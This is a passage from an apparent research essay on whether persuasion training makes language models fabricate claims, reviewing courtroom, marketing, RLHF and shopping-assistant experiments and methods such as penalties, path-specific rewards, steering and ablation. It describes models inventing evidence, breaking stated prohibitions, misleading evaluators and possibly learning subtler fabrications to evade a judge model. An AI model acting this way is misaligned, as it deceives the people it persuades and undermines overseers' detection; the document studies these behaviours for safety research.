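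In the penalty arm, fabrication would fall even if it had never persuaded anyone, because the model loses points for it. The belief shift is more useful. It is 0.15 lower than with the outcome reward, which is how much persuasion a developer would give up by training the model not to fabricate. Editing the fabrications out of the first model's messages might reduce the belief shift more, say by 0.20, because only a retrained model can find other ways to persuade. The penalty also removes 2 fabrications per game that survive training with the strict listener, where they were neither rewarded nor penalized.

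Reinforcement learning is partly random, so a second run of the same arm might end with four fabrications per game or with eight. Each arm therefore needs several training runs, because testing one trained model on thousands more games doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

### Training a prosecutor

The courtroom experiment by Wei and colleagues has an outcome reward and a penalty, but no strict listener or matched control. They trained two of Alibaba's open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,121 trials and tested them on another 100. In the main tests, the juror initially put the probability of guilt at 10%.

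After 100 steps of training with the outcome reward, the average rise in that probability grew from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. Fabrications increased from about one to more than six per game. In a trial over a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained 4B model cited a handwritten note and a surveillance video from a public house. Neither was in the evidence, and the video could not have existed, because the trials in the collection date from 1674 to 1913.

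Both models also fabricated more in two tasks they had not been trained on, persuading a buyer to view a house and giving nutrition advice. The trained model fabricated less often when the juror was easier to persuade. It fabricated something in 73% of games against a neutral juror, who started at 50%, and in nearly all games against the stubborn one.

The rules made fabrication unusually safe. The prosecutor's prompt asked for honesty, but the juror could not see the evidence list, and its instructions said that whatever evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. An invented note could therefore earn as much reward as a real one. Researchers could create a strict listener by giving the same juror the list and telling it to disregard anything not on it.

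### Which strategies went with success

Wei and colleagues collected 8,800 games with the stubborn juror to find out what the reward favoured. Some prompts told the model to use only one of 42 persuasion strategies. The researchers class 31 of these as aligned and 11 as misaligned. A judge model recorded which strategies appeared in each game.

Some cases are easier to win whatever the prosecutor does, and some prompts produce better arguments. The researchers therefore estimated how much, on average, each case and each combination of model and prompt affected the juror's final belief and the use of each strategy. They subtracted these effects from both measures and correlated what was left.

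The strategies most strongly associated with success included misrepresenting evidence, telling the juror what to believe and giving false information. Logical appeals and anchoring (setting an early reference point) were also associated with success. The reward apparently favoured several honest and dishonest methods, so training could reinforce whichever the model found most easily.

These correlations do not separate the effects of strategies that occur together. A game with an invented note may also contain more logical appeals, or more claims overall. The researchers seem to have run every case once with each model and prompt, since 100 cases times two models times 44 prompts equals the total of 8,800. The same data might therefore allow a cleaner comparison between the juror's average belief after prompts that called for false information and its average after prompts that called for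 logic. This would be an encouragement design, with the usual weakness that a prompt may change more than the number of false claims.

### Deception or hallucination?

Wei and colleagues tested whether the models recognized their own fabrications by asking about each claim twice, once outside the game with the case and the evidence in view, and once inside it, where the judge interrupted the prosecutor with a question and required a truthful answer. The models mistook more fabrications for facts inside the game. They also got worse at recognizing fabrications with training, although the fabrications from late in training were easier to spot. The researchers conclude that both deception and hallucination contribute to the fabrications.

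If the models fabricated mainly because they could not tell invented evidence from real evidence, teaching them the difference should reduce fabrication. Wei and colleagues added this training as a second objective alongside the outcome reward. The models learned to label four kinds of statement as true or false: earlier fabrications, real evidence, real evidence with one detail changed, and real evidence in different words. Half the examples were true, so a model could not succeed by calling everything false.

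The models became almost perfect at identifying fabrications, but used nearly as many misaligned strategies per game as models without this training. The penalty, by contrast, reduced misaligned strategies without significantly improving detection.

Hallucination therefore probably isn't the whole explanation, because the models kept using misaligned strategies even when they could identify fabrications on request. But this is weak evidence of deception, because a model that can label a statement when asked may not check each sentence as it writes. The measure is also coarse. It counts how many of the 11 strategies appear in a game, and false information counts once however many claims are fabricated, so the number of fabrications could fall from six to one without changing the score.

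### Penalizing eleven strategies at once

Wei and colleagues first changed the models' starting point and kept the reward the same. They listed the permitted and forbidden strategies in the prompt, and fine-tuned some copies of the models on 614 games that contained no misaligned strategies. With games written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the 4B model began reinforcement learning with 45% fewer misaligned strategies and the 8B model with 16% fewer.

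Under the outcome reward, the models soon went back to the forbidden strategies, though the copies that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini used them somewhat less. In some games, a model acknowledged the prohibition in its written reasoning and then violated it in its argument. We would expect further training to bring falsehoods back if the reward reinforces them. But the models might also have relearned them as a by-product of arguing more forcefully.

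The researchers then changed the reward, subtracting 0.3 for each of the 11 misaligned strategies that the judge found in a game. After 200 steps, misaligned strategies fell by 57% for the 4B model and 55% for the 8B model, while belief shift grew by only 27% and 26%. With the outcome reward alone, belief shift grew by 76% and 132% in 100 steps, though those models had a different prompt. Giving up the misaligned strategies probably made the models considerably less persuasive than they would otherwise have been.

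The experiment cannot show how much of the lost persuasion comes from giving up falsehood, because only four of the 11 strategies distort facts. The other seven put pressure on the juror, for instance through threats, impersonating an authority or announcing what the juror should now believe. Most of the reduction in strategy use was in these seven. A language model acting as juror may be unusually responsive to a prosecutor who declares that the probability of guilt now exceeds 90%. If so, losing that one tactic could explain much of the lost persuasion, even if the fabrications had contributed nothing.

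The penalty also gave the models little incentive to fabricate less often, because it counted each strategy only once per game. The first fabricated claim incurred a penalty of 0.3, and any later ones in the same game added nothing.

Penalizing only fabricated claims, and not the other ten strategies, would come closer to isolating the effect of falsehood. Researchers could also penalize the other ten strategies but not fabrication. If persuasion then fell as far as it did with all 11 penalized, fabrication would probably have contributed little. All these runs should have the same length and starting prompt. Wei and colleagues' confidence intervals come from evaluating each model five times, so they do not cover differences between training runs.

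### Simulated customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied tasks in which fabrication stayed rare, whereas it can become almost universal in a courtroom game. They trained Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. They prompted the models to stay truthful. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. One method fine-tuned the model on the winning messages. A second, called text feedback, also trained it to predict what the simulated people thought of each message.

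GPT-4o then compared each message with its source and flagged misrepresentation or disinformation. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The table corrects this by using text feedback for both figures. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained model, minus 50%.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Change in share of messages flagged (points) | Most that this change could explain |
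|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.52 | +0.36 | 69% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.93 | +0.32 | 5% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.04 | +1.53 | 50% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.87 | +1.33 | 27% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.51 | +3.13 | 42% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.43 | −2.25 | None |

The last column, which is not in the paper, assumes that every additional flagged message would have lost without its falsehood and won with it. A false claim is likely to have far less effect than that. Even under this assumption, the increase could explain only a twentieth of Llama's gain in sales, because the 14% rise in flagged pitches amounts to about three more in 1,024. People preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the untrained model's 56.2% of the time, so the gain in persuasion was real.

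These limits depend on GPT-4o finding the falsehoods. El and Zou checked only 20 messages by hand for each type of problem, which is too few to rule out that GPT-4o missed many. The limits also exclude falsehoods that the untrained model already told and that training made more persuasive.

El and Zou report strong positive correlations between success and misaligned behaviour in eight of ten combinations of model and problem. But each correlation involves at most three versions of a model, the untrained one and the two trained ones. If training increases both success and falsehood, these points will tend to correlate whether or not the falsehood contributed to the success. Success and falsehood also did not always rise together. Fine-tuning Qwen on its winning sales pitches raised its win rate by just 0.08 points but increased misrepresentation by more than half, while Llama's social media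 posts became more successful and more accurate.

El and Zou repeated the training with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of by a biography. The campaign statements gained even more votes than before, but on average the models produced no more election disinformation. Winning over that audience evidently did not require more disinformation.

Neither audience could see the product description, biography or news story behind a message. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalize fabrications because they know things that simulated users do not. Showing the simulated audience that source material would test this directly.

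### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which a reward model learns from people's ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used this method to train a model that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right. With a reward model based on public comparisons of chatbots, evaluators' approval rose by 9.4 points while correctness hardly changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of the answers before and 70.2% after.

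Wen and colleagues then trained another copy of the model, rewarding correct answers instead of approval, and tested it on 160 of the original 250 questions. Correctness rose, and evaluators accepted wrong answers much less often than they did after training on approval. This supports the idea that the flawed reward caused the misleading arguments.

But the new reward also removed any incentive to persuade. The arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. They may have accepted fewer wrong answers because the model argued badly, not because it relied less on falsehood. Rewarding approval only when the answer is correct would be a closer comparison, because the model would still have to persuade.

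The experiment also suggests that training can make fabrications more convincing without making them more common. Both the original and the trained model invented evidence, but the original model's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and evaluators found the trained model's more convincing. Counting false claims would not reveal this change. The paper lists only the question and answer options as the model's training input, so the model may have had no passage to quote and little evidence to offer except what it invented.

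Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a shopping assistant that knew whether the cheapest product had a feature the customer wanted. They compared Llama 3 8B before and after training for customer satisfaction:

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the product had the feature, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
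| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products. Its answers changed much less than its claims did, so they argue that it had become uncommitted to reporting the truth rather than confused about it. Wei and colleagues' prosecutors, by contrast, seemed to get worse at recognizing fabrications. Approval and persuasion rewards may therefore increase falsehood whether or not the model loses knowledge.

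Liang and colleagues next examined which kinds of statement were associated with poor purchases. After training, paltering was associated with a larger loss to the customer than unverified claims were. But this regression measures harm to customers, while the reward was based on their satisfaction. A statement can please a customer, cost them money, or both. To learn whether the false claims earned the reward, researchers could train a copy of the model on ratings that customers give after finding out whether the product has the feature. Customers would then have discovered a false "yes" before giving their rating, so it would no longer please them.

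### Rewards that ignore the effect of falsehood

Removing any reward a model gains from falsehood is a cleaner test than penalizing falsehood. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes how to remove the reward for influencing any variable that an agent should not use as a means to an end. The method computes the reward as if the agent's action had not changed that variable.

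In one example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Under a *path-specific objective*, training calculates every reward as if the person were still in the way, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent will use the short path.

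Let *a* be the action, *ā* a default action and Z the protected variable. The agent maximizes U(a, Z(ā)), the utility it would get from taking action *a* if Z had the value it would have under *ā*. This has the same structure as Y(1, M(0)), which is used to define the natural direct effect. This objective removes the agent's instrumental control incentive over Z.

For a persuasive chatbot, Z has to be the false claims. If Z were the listener's belief, persuasion itself would receive no reward. Suppose a prosecutor's speech raises a juror's estimated probability of guilt by 0.30 with an invented note and by 0.20 without it. The outcome reward is 0.30. A penalty of 0.3 for fabrication reduces the reward to 0, which also discourages the honest parts of the speech. Under the path-specific objective, software removes the note, a copy of the juror reads the edited speech, and the reward is 0.20.

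Removing the note corresponds to the deletion comparison. Software could instead replace the note with real evidence, so that inventing a claim would earn the same reward as finding a true one. If fabrication rises when the juror scores speeches with the note replaced but not when it scores them with the note removed, training is reinforcing the additional claims, not their falsity. If fabrication rises in both cases, it is probably incidental. For example, the best speeches may happen to contain more fabrications, and training reinforces everything in them.

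To apply the objective, researchers must estimate what Z would have been. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how Z normally changes, or holding Z at its initial value. For a single message, the starting model can serve as the default policy. In a conversation, earlier claims affect the listener's replies, which affect later claims. Farquhar and colleagues note that researchers cannot identify path-specific effects beyond one time step from experiments alone, so they need further assumptions or a simulator.

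A variable can still change after the incentive to change it is removed. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommendation system, removing its incentive to change users' preferences. The preferences still drifted, though more slowly than under ordinary training, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Likewise, a chatbot could keep fabricating out of ignorance or habit after it loses the incentive to. Researchers would count this as a failure if they were testing a safety method, but in a causal experiment they want to measure how much fabrication remains.

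### What the judge misses

All these designs depend on a detector of false claims, which applies the penalty, edits the speech or acts as the strict listener. Training may then reward the model for evading the detector instead of for being accurate.

Suppose a model makes 6 fabrications per game and the judge catches 80% of them, or 4.8. After penalty training, the judge finds 1.8. If it still catches 80%, the model now makes 2.25 fabrications per game. But if the new fabrications are subtler and the judge catches only 40%, the model makes 4.5. Persuasion might then hardly change, and researchers who trusted the judge's count would wrongly conclude that the false claims had not helped the model persuade.

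Wei and colleagues' experiment is vulnerable to this problem. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B served as both the juror and the judge that applied the penalty and did the final scoring. The judge's instructions for finding fabrications covered specific inventions, such as a named person, an object, a document or a date. They excluded unjustified conclusions, statements that something was absent, and doubtful cases. A model could therefore avoid the penalty by replacing an invented letter with a vague insinuation. Using a DeepSeek model as the juror produced a similar-looking trade-off between persuasion and misaligned strategies, but did not test the judge.

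People reviewed the judge's verdicts on 30 games from four models, two of which had trained with the penalty, and agreed with 95% of them. Reviewers who see a verdict first may be inclined to accept it, and the combined agreement rate could hide a lower rate for the two penalized models.

Researchers can guard against missed fabrications by scoring the final models with a judge not used in training, and by having people check random samples from every arm, including claims the judge accepted. They can also write fabrications in the style of each trained model, add them to its messages and measure how many the judge finds. Some tasks hardly need a judge. In the house-viewing task that Wei and colleagues used, the facts are five yes-or-no features, such as whether the house has a garage. If the seller had to state them in a fixed format, a simple program could compare each statement with the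 true value, so the seller could not hide a false claim by rewording it.

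## Can ablation and steering stand in for changing the false claims?

Editing a chatbot's messages requires a suitable true substitute for every false claim, and retraining a model under a different reward takes many training runs. If researchers have access to a model's internal calculations, it is easier to change those calculations while the model writes, so that it makes fewer false claims, and see whether it becomes less persuasive. But the change may also affect the model's tone, its arguments or the number of claims it makes.

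### Removing, adding and copying

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each word or piece of a word as a list of activations, h, often several thousand numbers long. A *direction*, v, is a fixed list of the same length, scaled so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1. Multiplying the matching numbers in h and v and adding the results gives h·v, which measures how strongly v is present in h. To find a direction for fabrication, researchers typically subtract the average activations for honest replies from the average for fabricated ones.

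*Ablation* removes the direction v by replacing h with h − (h·v)v. For example, if h = (4, 2) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then h·v = 4, and ablation leaves (1.6, −1.2), which has no component along v.

*Steering* replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. In the toy case, α = −4 gives the same result as ablation. But if another word's activations have h·v = 1, the same steering changes h·v to −3, while ablation changes it to 0. Steering can therefore push activations well past the point where they have no component along v.

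The third operation is copying, which researchers call *activation patching*. They save some of the model's activations as it processes one text, then insert them at the same place as it processes another.

### Mediation inside a network

Causal mediation analysis became popular for language models when Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues used it to study gender bias in GPT-2 in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. To find how much of this change passed through a particular *neuron* (one of the numbers inside a layer), they kept "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it takes for "man". This gives the natural indirect effect by Pearl's formula, the one that produced 0.4 in the first worked example. For the natural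 direct effect, they used "man" but set the neuron to its "nurse" value.

A small part of the network accounted for most of the bias. In a related test with pronouns, Vig and colleagues changed the *attention heads*, which carry information from one word to another. Changing 10 of the 144 heads in the small version of GPT-2 had as large an effect as changing them all.

Unlike a person, a network can process the same sentence any number of times with nothing carrying over between runs. Vig and colleagues point out that its output can be produced under any combination of interventions. This lets researchers compute natural effects for each sentence without a cross-world assumption.

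The same method works when the treatment is training. The trained and untrained models usually have the same structure, so researchers can give both the same text and copy activations from one into the other. If the outcome is the probability of stating that burglary has doubled, they can compute every quantity they need. This works best for the next word, because once the two models have written different sentences, their activations no longer correspond position by position.

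The calculation also covers only the text, not how far a false claim in it moves a listener. Researchers can't rerun a human listener, so estimating that effect requires the usual causal assumptions. If the listener is another language model, like the juror in Wei and colleagues' courtroom, researchers can rerun it too, but the answer then holds only for that juror.

### What to intervene on

*The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), compares the parts of a network that researchers have treated as mediators. A whole layer is easy to locate but does many things at once. Neurons are also existing parts of the model, and researchers can test them one by one, but a concept may not match any single neuron. A direction can match a concept more closely, but finding one requires an extra tool, such as a classifier, which may introduce errors.

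Recent work suggests that neurons are more useful than many researchers had thought. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will fire.

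Neither result means that switching off one part of a model would stop fabrication. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get one fact wrong. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, so switching it off to stop an error about one could cause an error about the other.

### A design with random directions

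Suppose researchers have a direction v that separates a trained chatbot's false claims from its accurate ones. They could run the trained and untrained models in three conditions each: unchanged, steered away from v, and steered by the same amount along a random direction. The random direction shows how much persuasion the model loses just because someone has disturbed its calculations. Here are some invented results:

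| | False claims | All claims | Words | Confidence (1–10) | Opinion change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, unchanged | 4 | 20 | 400 | 8 | 6.0 |
| Trained, steered away from v | 1 | 20 | 400 | 8 | 5.4 |
| Trained, random direction | 4 | 20 | 400 | 8 | 5.6 |
| Untrained, unchanged | 1 | 10 | 250 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Untrained, steered away from v | 1 | 10 | 250 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Untrained, random direction | 1 | 10 | 250 | 6 | 2.7 |

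Steering the trained model away from v results in three fewer false claims and lowers persuasion by 0.6 points. Steering with the random direction doesn't change the number of false claims but still lowers persuasion by 0.4 points. The difference is 0.2 points, or about 0.07 points per false claim removed. Since the total stays at 20 claims, this is a replacement comparison.

The untrained model provides a further check for side effects. Steering doesn't change its false claims, so v should lower its score no more than a random direction does, and both lower it by 0.3 points. If v had lowered it by 0.2 points more than the random direction did, side effects alone could have explained the whole result for the trained model.

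The estimate of 0.07 still depends on the exclusion restriction, the assumption that steering affects persuasion only through the false claims, apart from the damage that a random direction also does. Even a small violation would invalidate the estimate. For example, if steering had also cut the total number of claims from 20 to 19, and each claim adds 0.3 points, the missing claim would account for more than the entire 0.2. Changes in length or confidence could invalidate the estimate in the same way. Before recruiting anyone, researchers should look for a steering direction and strength that don't change the total number of claims, the length or the confidence.

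By the formula used for the editing experiment, this experiment would also need about 88,200 listeners per group to detect a difference of 0.2 points, if opinion change has a standard deviation of 15 points. Each group would be larger than all three of Hackenburg and colleagues' studies for *Science* combined. Steering takes little effort to apply, but it doesn't make small effects on people easier to detect.

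### Choosing the controls

Steering a model along a random direction can change its behavior. In a steering experiment on the open model OLMo, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) found that one random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) used three random directions for each test on a newer OLMo model. Their effects stayed near zero, while directions for character traits had effects 3 to 10 times as large. Nobody can tell in advance whether random directions will affect a given chatbot, so researchers should try many of them and report the spread of their effects.

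For ablation, a control of "equal size" has to move the activation as far as removing v does. Removing a random direction is usually not enough. If an activation has 4,096 numbers, a random direction accounts on average for only 1/4,096 of its squared length, so removing it barely changes the activation, whereas removing v may change it a lot.

A random direction may also be too easy a comparison, because most random directions have little to do with anything the model is calculating. Stricter controls use the same procedure that produced v. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* also shuffled the labels on its examples before computing a direction. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) added ten new roles to an existing direction for detecting lies and saw a sizeable improvement. They also built directions from 35 arbitrarily chosen roles, and found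 that adding random roles to random directions sometimes produced gains just as large. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) compared its ten most frequent deception-related features with 100 random groups of ten other features.

It also helps to ask steered models questions that the steering should not affect. *AntiPaSTO* (2026), which steers models towards honesty, includes questions such as whether to choose blue or red. If the steering changes that choice, it is probably affecting more than honesty.

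### What steering experiments have found

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios in which it had a reason to deceive but no instruction to. Luikham then regenerated the replies that a judge model had rated as fabricated, this time subtracting a fabrication direction. A direction from instructed deception turned 96.6% of them honest, and one from uninstructed deception turned 86.2% honest. Six random directions averaged 35%.

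The effect is large, but the sample was small. The percentages fit 28 and 25 out of 29 scenarios. Steering that had nothing to do with fabrication also removed 35% of the fabrications. Some of these may have disappeared only because the model wrote the reply again, and a control with no steering would show how many. A reply counted as "honest" if its fabrication score was below 50 out of 100, so a reply that avoided the question could pass. That would be closer to deleting a false claim than to replacing it. Steering at strengths above 1.0 also made the text less coherent, which would matter a great deal in a persuasion study.

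Adding the directions worked too, raising the average fabrication score on the uninstructed scenarios from 6.2 to 84.8 with the direction from instructed deception and to 45.9 with the other direction. An experimenter could in principle use this method to add falsehoods to an honest chatbot's replies.

*Rift* (2026) had less success. Its direction detected lies well, ranking a random lie above a random honest answer 93% of the time, but adding it to a model produced no specific, plausible false answers to the eight test questions. An initial count had scored all eight answers as wrong, but the steered text was incoherent, with "Harmony" in place of Mercury and "Snowfall" in place of Everest. Moderate steering only made the model say it wasn't sure.

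Detection and steering also worked best at different places in Luikham's experiment. The best place to compute a steering direction was the last word of the prompt, where a probe could barely distinguish honest from deceptive uninstructed replies. The direction that best detects falsehoods may therefore be the wrong one for steering.

Steering can also change which kind of falsehood a model produces. Al Zami and colleagues computed a "knowledge direction" by comparing questions a model can answer with questions nobody can. When they subtracted it, the rate at which the model falsely denied knowing an answer rose from 0.05 to 0.70, while random directions raised it by at most 0.10. The runs were small, and the AI assistant that read the answers knew which condition each came from. If the direction tracks what the model knows, which Al Zami and colleagues consider unproven, the steered model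 may no longer have registered that it knew the answer. Its denials would then be more like sincere errors than lies, and a study that used them to measure the effects of lying would be mislabelled.

A more targeted approach is to steer the model when it decides. *The Point of No Return* (2026) looks for the sentence in a model's written reasoning where it commits to deceiving someone. In one case, an investment adviser weighs the client's interests against its own commission, then chooses the option that pays it more. The method computes an honest-minus-deceptive direction from such sentences and adds it only at selected attention heads. Changing fewer parts of the model should cause fewer side effects, though researchers would still have to measure them.

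### Steering as a treatment for human listeners

Researchers have already used steering as the randomized treatment in a large trial with people. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used steering to make five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Of the 3,534 UK adults in the trial, 2,028 talked to their assigned version every weekday for four weeks, and the rest talked to theirs once.

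Before the trial, a separate group of 297 people rated the versions. The steered behaviour increased linearly with steering strength, and the text stayed coherent. A persuasion study would need the same preparation, with fact-checkers counting the false claims at each strength.

People found moderately relationship-seeking versions the most engaging and liked the extreme ones less. If false claims work like this, comparing only the extremes could give an average effect near zero, while testing several steering strengths would show the rise and fall.

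Kirk and colleagues steered a bundle of behaviours, including humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience (which are false when a chatbot makes them). That suits a study of relationship-seeking as a whole, but the trial cannot separate the effect of the false claims from that of the warmth. The safest reading of falsehood steering is that researchers have randomly encouraged the model to be accurate, much like the encouragement designs described earlier.

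### Comparing and transplanting weights

Post-training changes a model's *weights*, the stored numbers that determine how it turns text into activations. Intervening on these changes gets closer to the question of what training did. Let W₀ be the untrained weights and W₁ the trained ones. Researchers can build a model with weights

W₀ + s(W₁ − W₀),

where s = 0 gives the untrained model, s = 1 the trained one and s = 0.5 a model halfway between. They can also apply the change to some layers only.

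If transplanting the trained middle layers into the untrained model raised its false claims from 1 to 4 but left opinion change at 3.0, extra falsehood alone would not be enough to make that model more persuasive. It might still contribute alongside the other changes, so researchers should also put the untrained middle layers back into the trained model. The two experiments can give different results for the same reason that the indirect effect in the first worked example was 0.4 in the untrained model and 0.8 in the trained one.

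It is hard to guess which parts to transplant. *What Changed?* (2022) reports mediation analyses of versions of GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning and training to reduce gender bias. Fine-tuning changed the behaviour of neurons in the first two layers the most, while the layers containing the most important attention heads varied between models. A mediator found in the original model may therefore not be the right one after further training.

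Comparing each neuron with its earlier version is a more systematic search. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, did this for open models that had acquired hidden behaviours through other training, and the comparison helped an auditor find them. They report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had from pretraining. This is a reason to restore a neuron's old weights instead of switching it off, which would also remove whatever it did before.

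None of this would work directly on the running example, because Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model did not change the chatbot's weights. Researchers would need to intervene on the reward model instead. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, lets them copy activations inside reward models. They could remove a direction that distinguishes true claims from false ones, let the altered reward model choose again from the same dozen drafts, and see whether it picks drafts with fewer false claims. They would then need human listeners to test whether those drafts are less persuasive.

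### Steering during training

Researchers can also keep the reward the same and steer the model during training. For example, they can remove the fabrication direction at every step, so that the model has to get its reward by other means. If persuasion grows as much as it does without the ablation, and fabrication doesn't, the false claims were probably unnecessary. But if fabrication raises the reward, the model may learn to produce it through other directions, and the number of false claims would rise again despite the ablation. That would be evidence that training favours fabrication, provided that an equally long run with an unrelated reward doesn't show the same rise.

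Another version *adds* the direction during training and removes it afterwards. The model already fabricates with the direction added, so the reward creates less pressure to build the habit into its weights. This may leave a more honest model, but it is harder to interpret as a causal test. The model may have learned arguments that depend on the added direction, and removing it could weaken them for reasons unrelated to falsehood.

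Both versions assume that v keeps its meaning as the weights change. Researchers should recompute it at intervals and check that it still affects false claims. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) steered a model with a direction taken from a related fine-tuned version after the standard method failed to find one, but it leaves open whether its overall findings would hold after fine-tuning.

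### When an intervention misleads

Researchers can use an unnatural intervention to measure how false claims affect listeners, as long as it removes the claims and changes nothing else in the text. But to explain why the model makes false claims, they have to intervene on the process that normally produces them.

Directions that mix several concepts are a problem for both purposes. Al Zami and colleagues studied lies in which models denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions, which made up 125 of Llama's 139 lies. Their directions for deceptive characters seemed to pick out these lies but mostly tracked the wording of a denial. When lies and honest denials used identical words, the three main directions did no better than random ones on Llama and Qwen. Subtracting such a direction might change a model's phrasing without changing its willingness to deceive. *What Models Express, Suppress,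 and Resist* also found that some trait directions interfere with each other when combined, and it rejects the idea that each one works like a slider. An editing experiment could help because its matched pairs of true and false claims differ in little besides truth, which makes them well suited to computing a direction.

An intervention can also produce activations unlike any that occur naturally. Suppose a model's natural activations, reduced to two numbers, always lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, as (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) do. Replacing the second number of the first point with that of the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which is at a distance of 1.27. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that in simple settings like this, enough copying always produces such points, and shows that several popular methods produce them in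 practice. The model's response to such activations may reveal little about its usual behaviour.

*reward-lens* checks how far an altered activation is from the normal range, allowing for how much each value usually varies, and flags it if the distance exceeds a threshold. If the alteration also has at least a tenth of the effect under study, the library marks it as potentially spurious. The typical distance grows with the number of values in the activation, so researchers should set the threshold using unaltered activations. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by steering along the curved surface on which natural activations lie, instead of in a straight line that may leave it.

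Other parts of the network may compensate for an ablation, an effect called *self-repair*. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) lists it among the complications of reasoning about what happens after an intervention. Suppose one component produces three of a chatbot's four false claims, but when researchers remove it, later layers produce two of those three. False claims fall only from four to three, and the component looks much less important than it was. Dividing the lost persuasion by the *observed* drop in false claims partly corrects for this, but it doesn't help if the later layers compensate in another way, such as by making the argument more emotional.

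### Effects that the network does not normally produce

In one strange failure, a direction appears to carry information but doesn't. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden neurons. In a version with simple numbers, the first neuron copies the input but has no connection to the output. The second has an output weight of 2 but is always 0. The third copies the input and passes it on, so it is the only one that affects the output.

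An input of 1 makes the neurons (1, 0, 1) and the output 1. An input of 3 makes them (3, 0, 3) and the output 3. Suppose we copy only the component along the direction halfway between the first two neurons from the second run into the first. The neurons become (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The output changes because variation in the disconnected first neuron has activated the dormant second one, so this direction only appears to carry the input to the output. Copying the first two neurons in full gives (3, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1.

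Comparing the two kinds of copying is therefore a useful test. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a result from the earlier paper in which copying along one direction cut the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while copying the whole component containing that direction changed the preference by only 8%. Methods that search for the direction with the largest effect are especially likely to find such cases. *Whose Effect Is It?* also notes a reply by Wu and colleagues, who argue that such effects can still be meaningful.

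Intervening on a direction could likewise reduce a chatbot's false claims by activating something that plays no part in its ordinary behaviour, such as a dormant habit of refusing to give figures. A developer might find the intervention useful, and it might even serve to test listeners, but it would not show that training had made the chatbot fabricate by changing that direction.

### How far to rely on mechanistic accounts

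A complete description of how a model turns its training into false claims would remove many of these doubts, because researchers would know which parts to change and what else those parts do. Researchers are not close to such a description for large chatbots. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain models fully by breaking them into components. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity and investigating why it misbehaved. A full account has proved difficult, and newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes tools for looking inside them more urgent. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar move that Google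 DeepMind's team had made a year earlier.

Cammarata is more optimistic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and that most neurons are now understandable even in very large models. Even if he is right, understanding individual neurons falls short of tracing every route by which a reward for persuasion leads a model to invent a statistic.

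For now, an ablation that leaves persuasion unchanged can't show that falsehood contributed nothing to it, since the model may still produce the same false claims through other mechanisms. A diagram of the components involved can't replace counting the false claims and measuring what listeners think.

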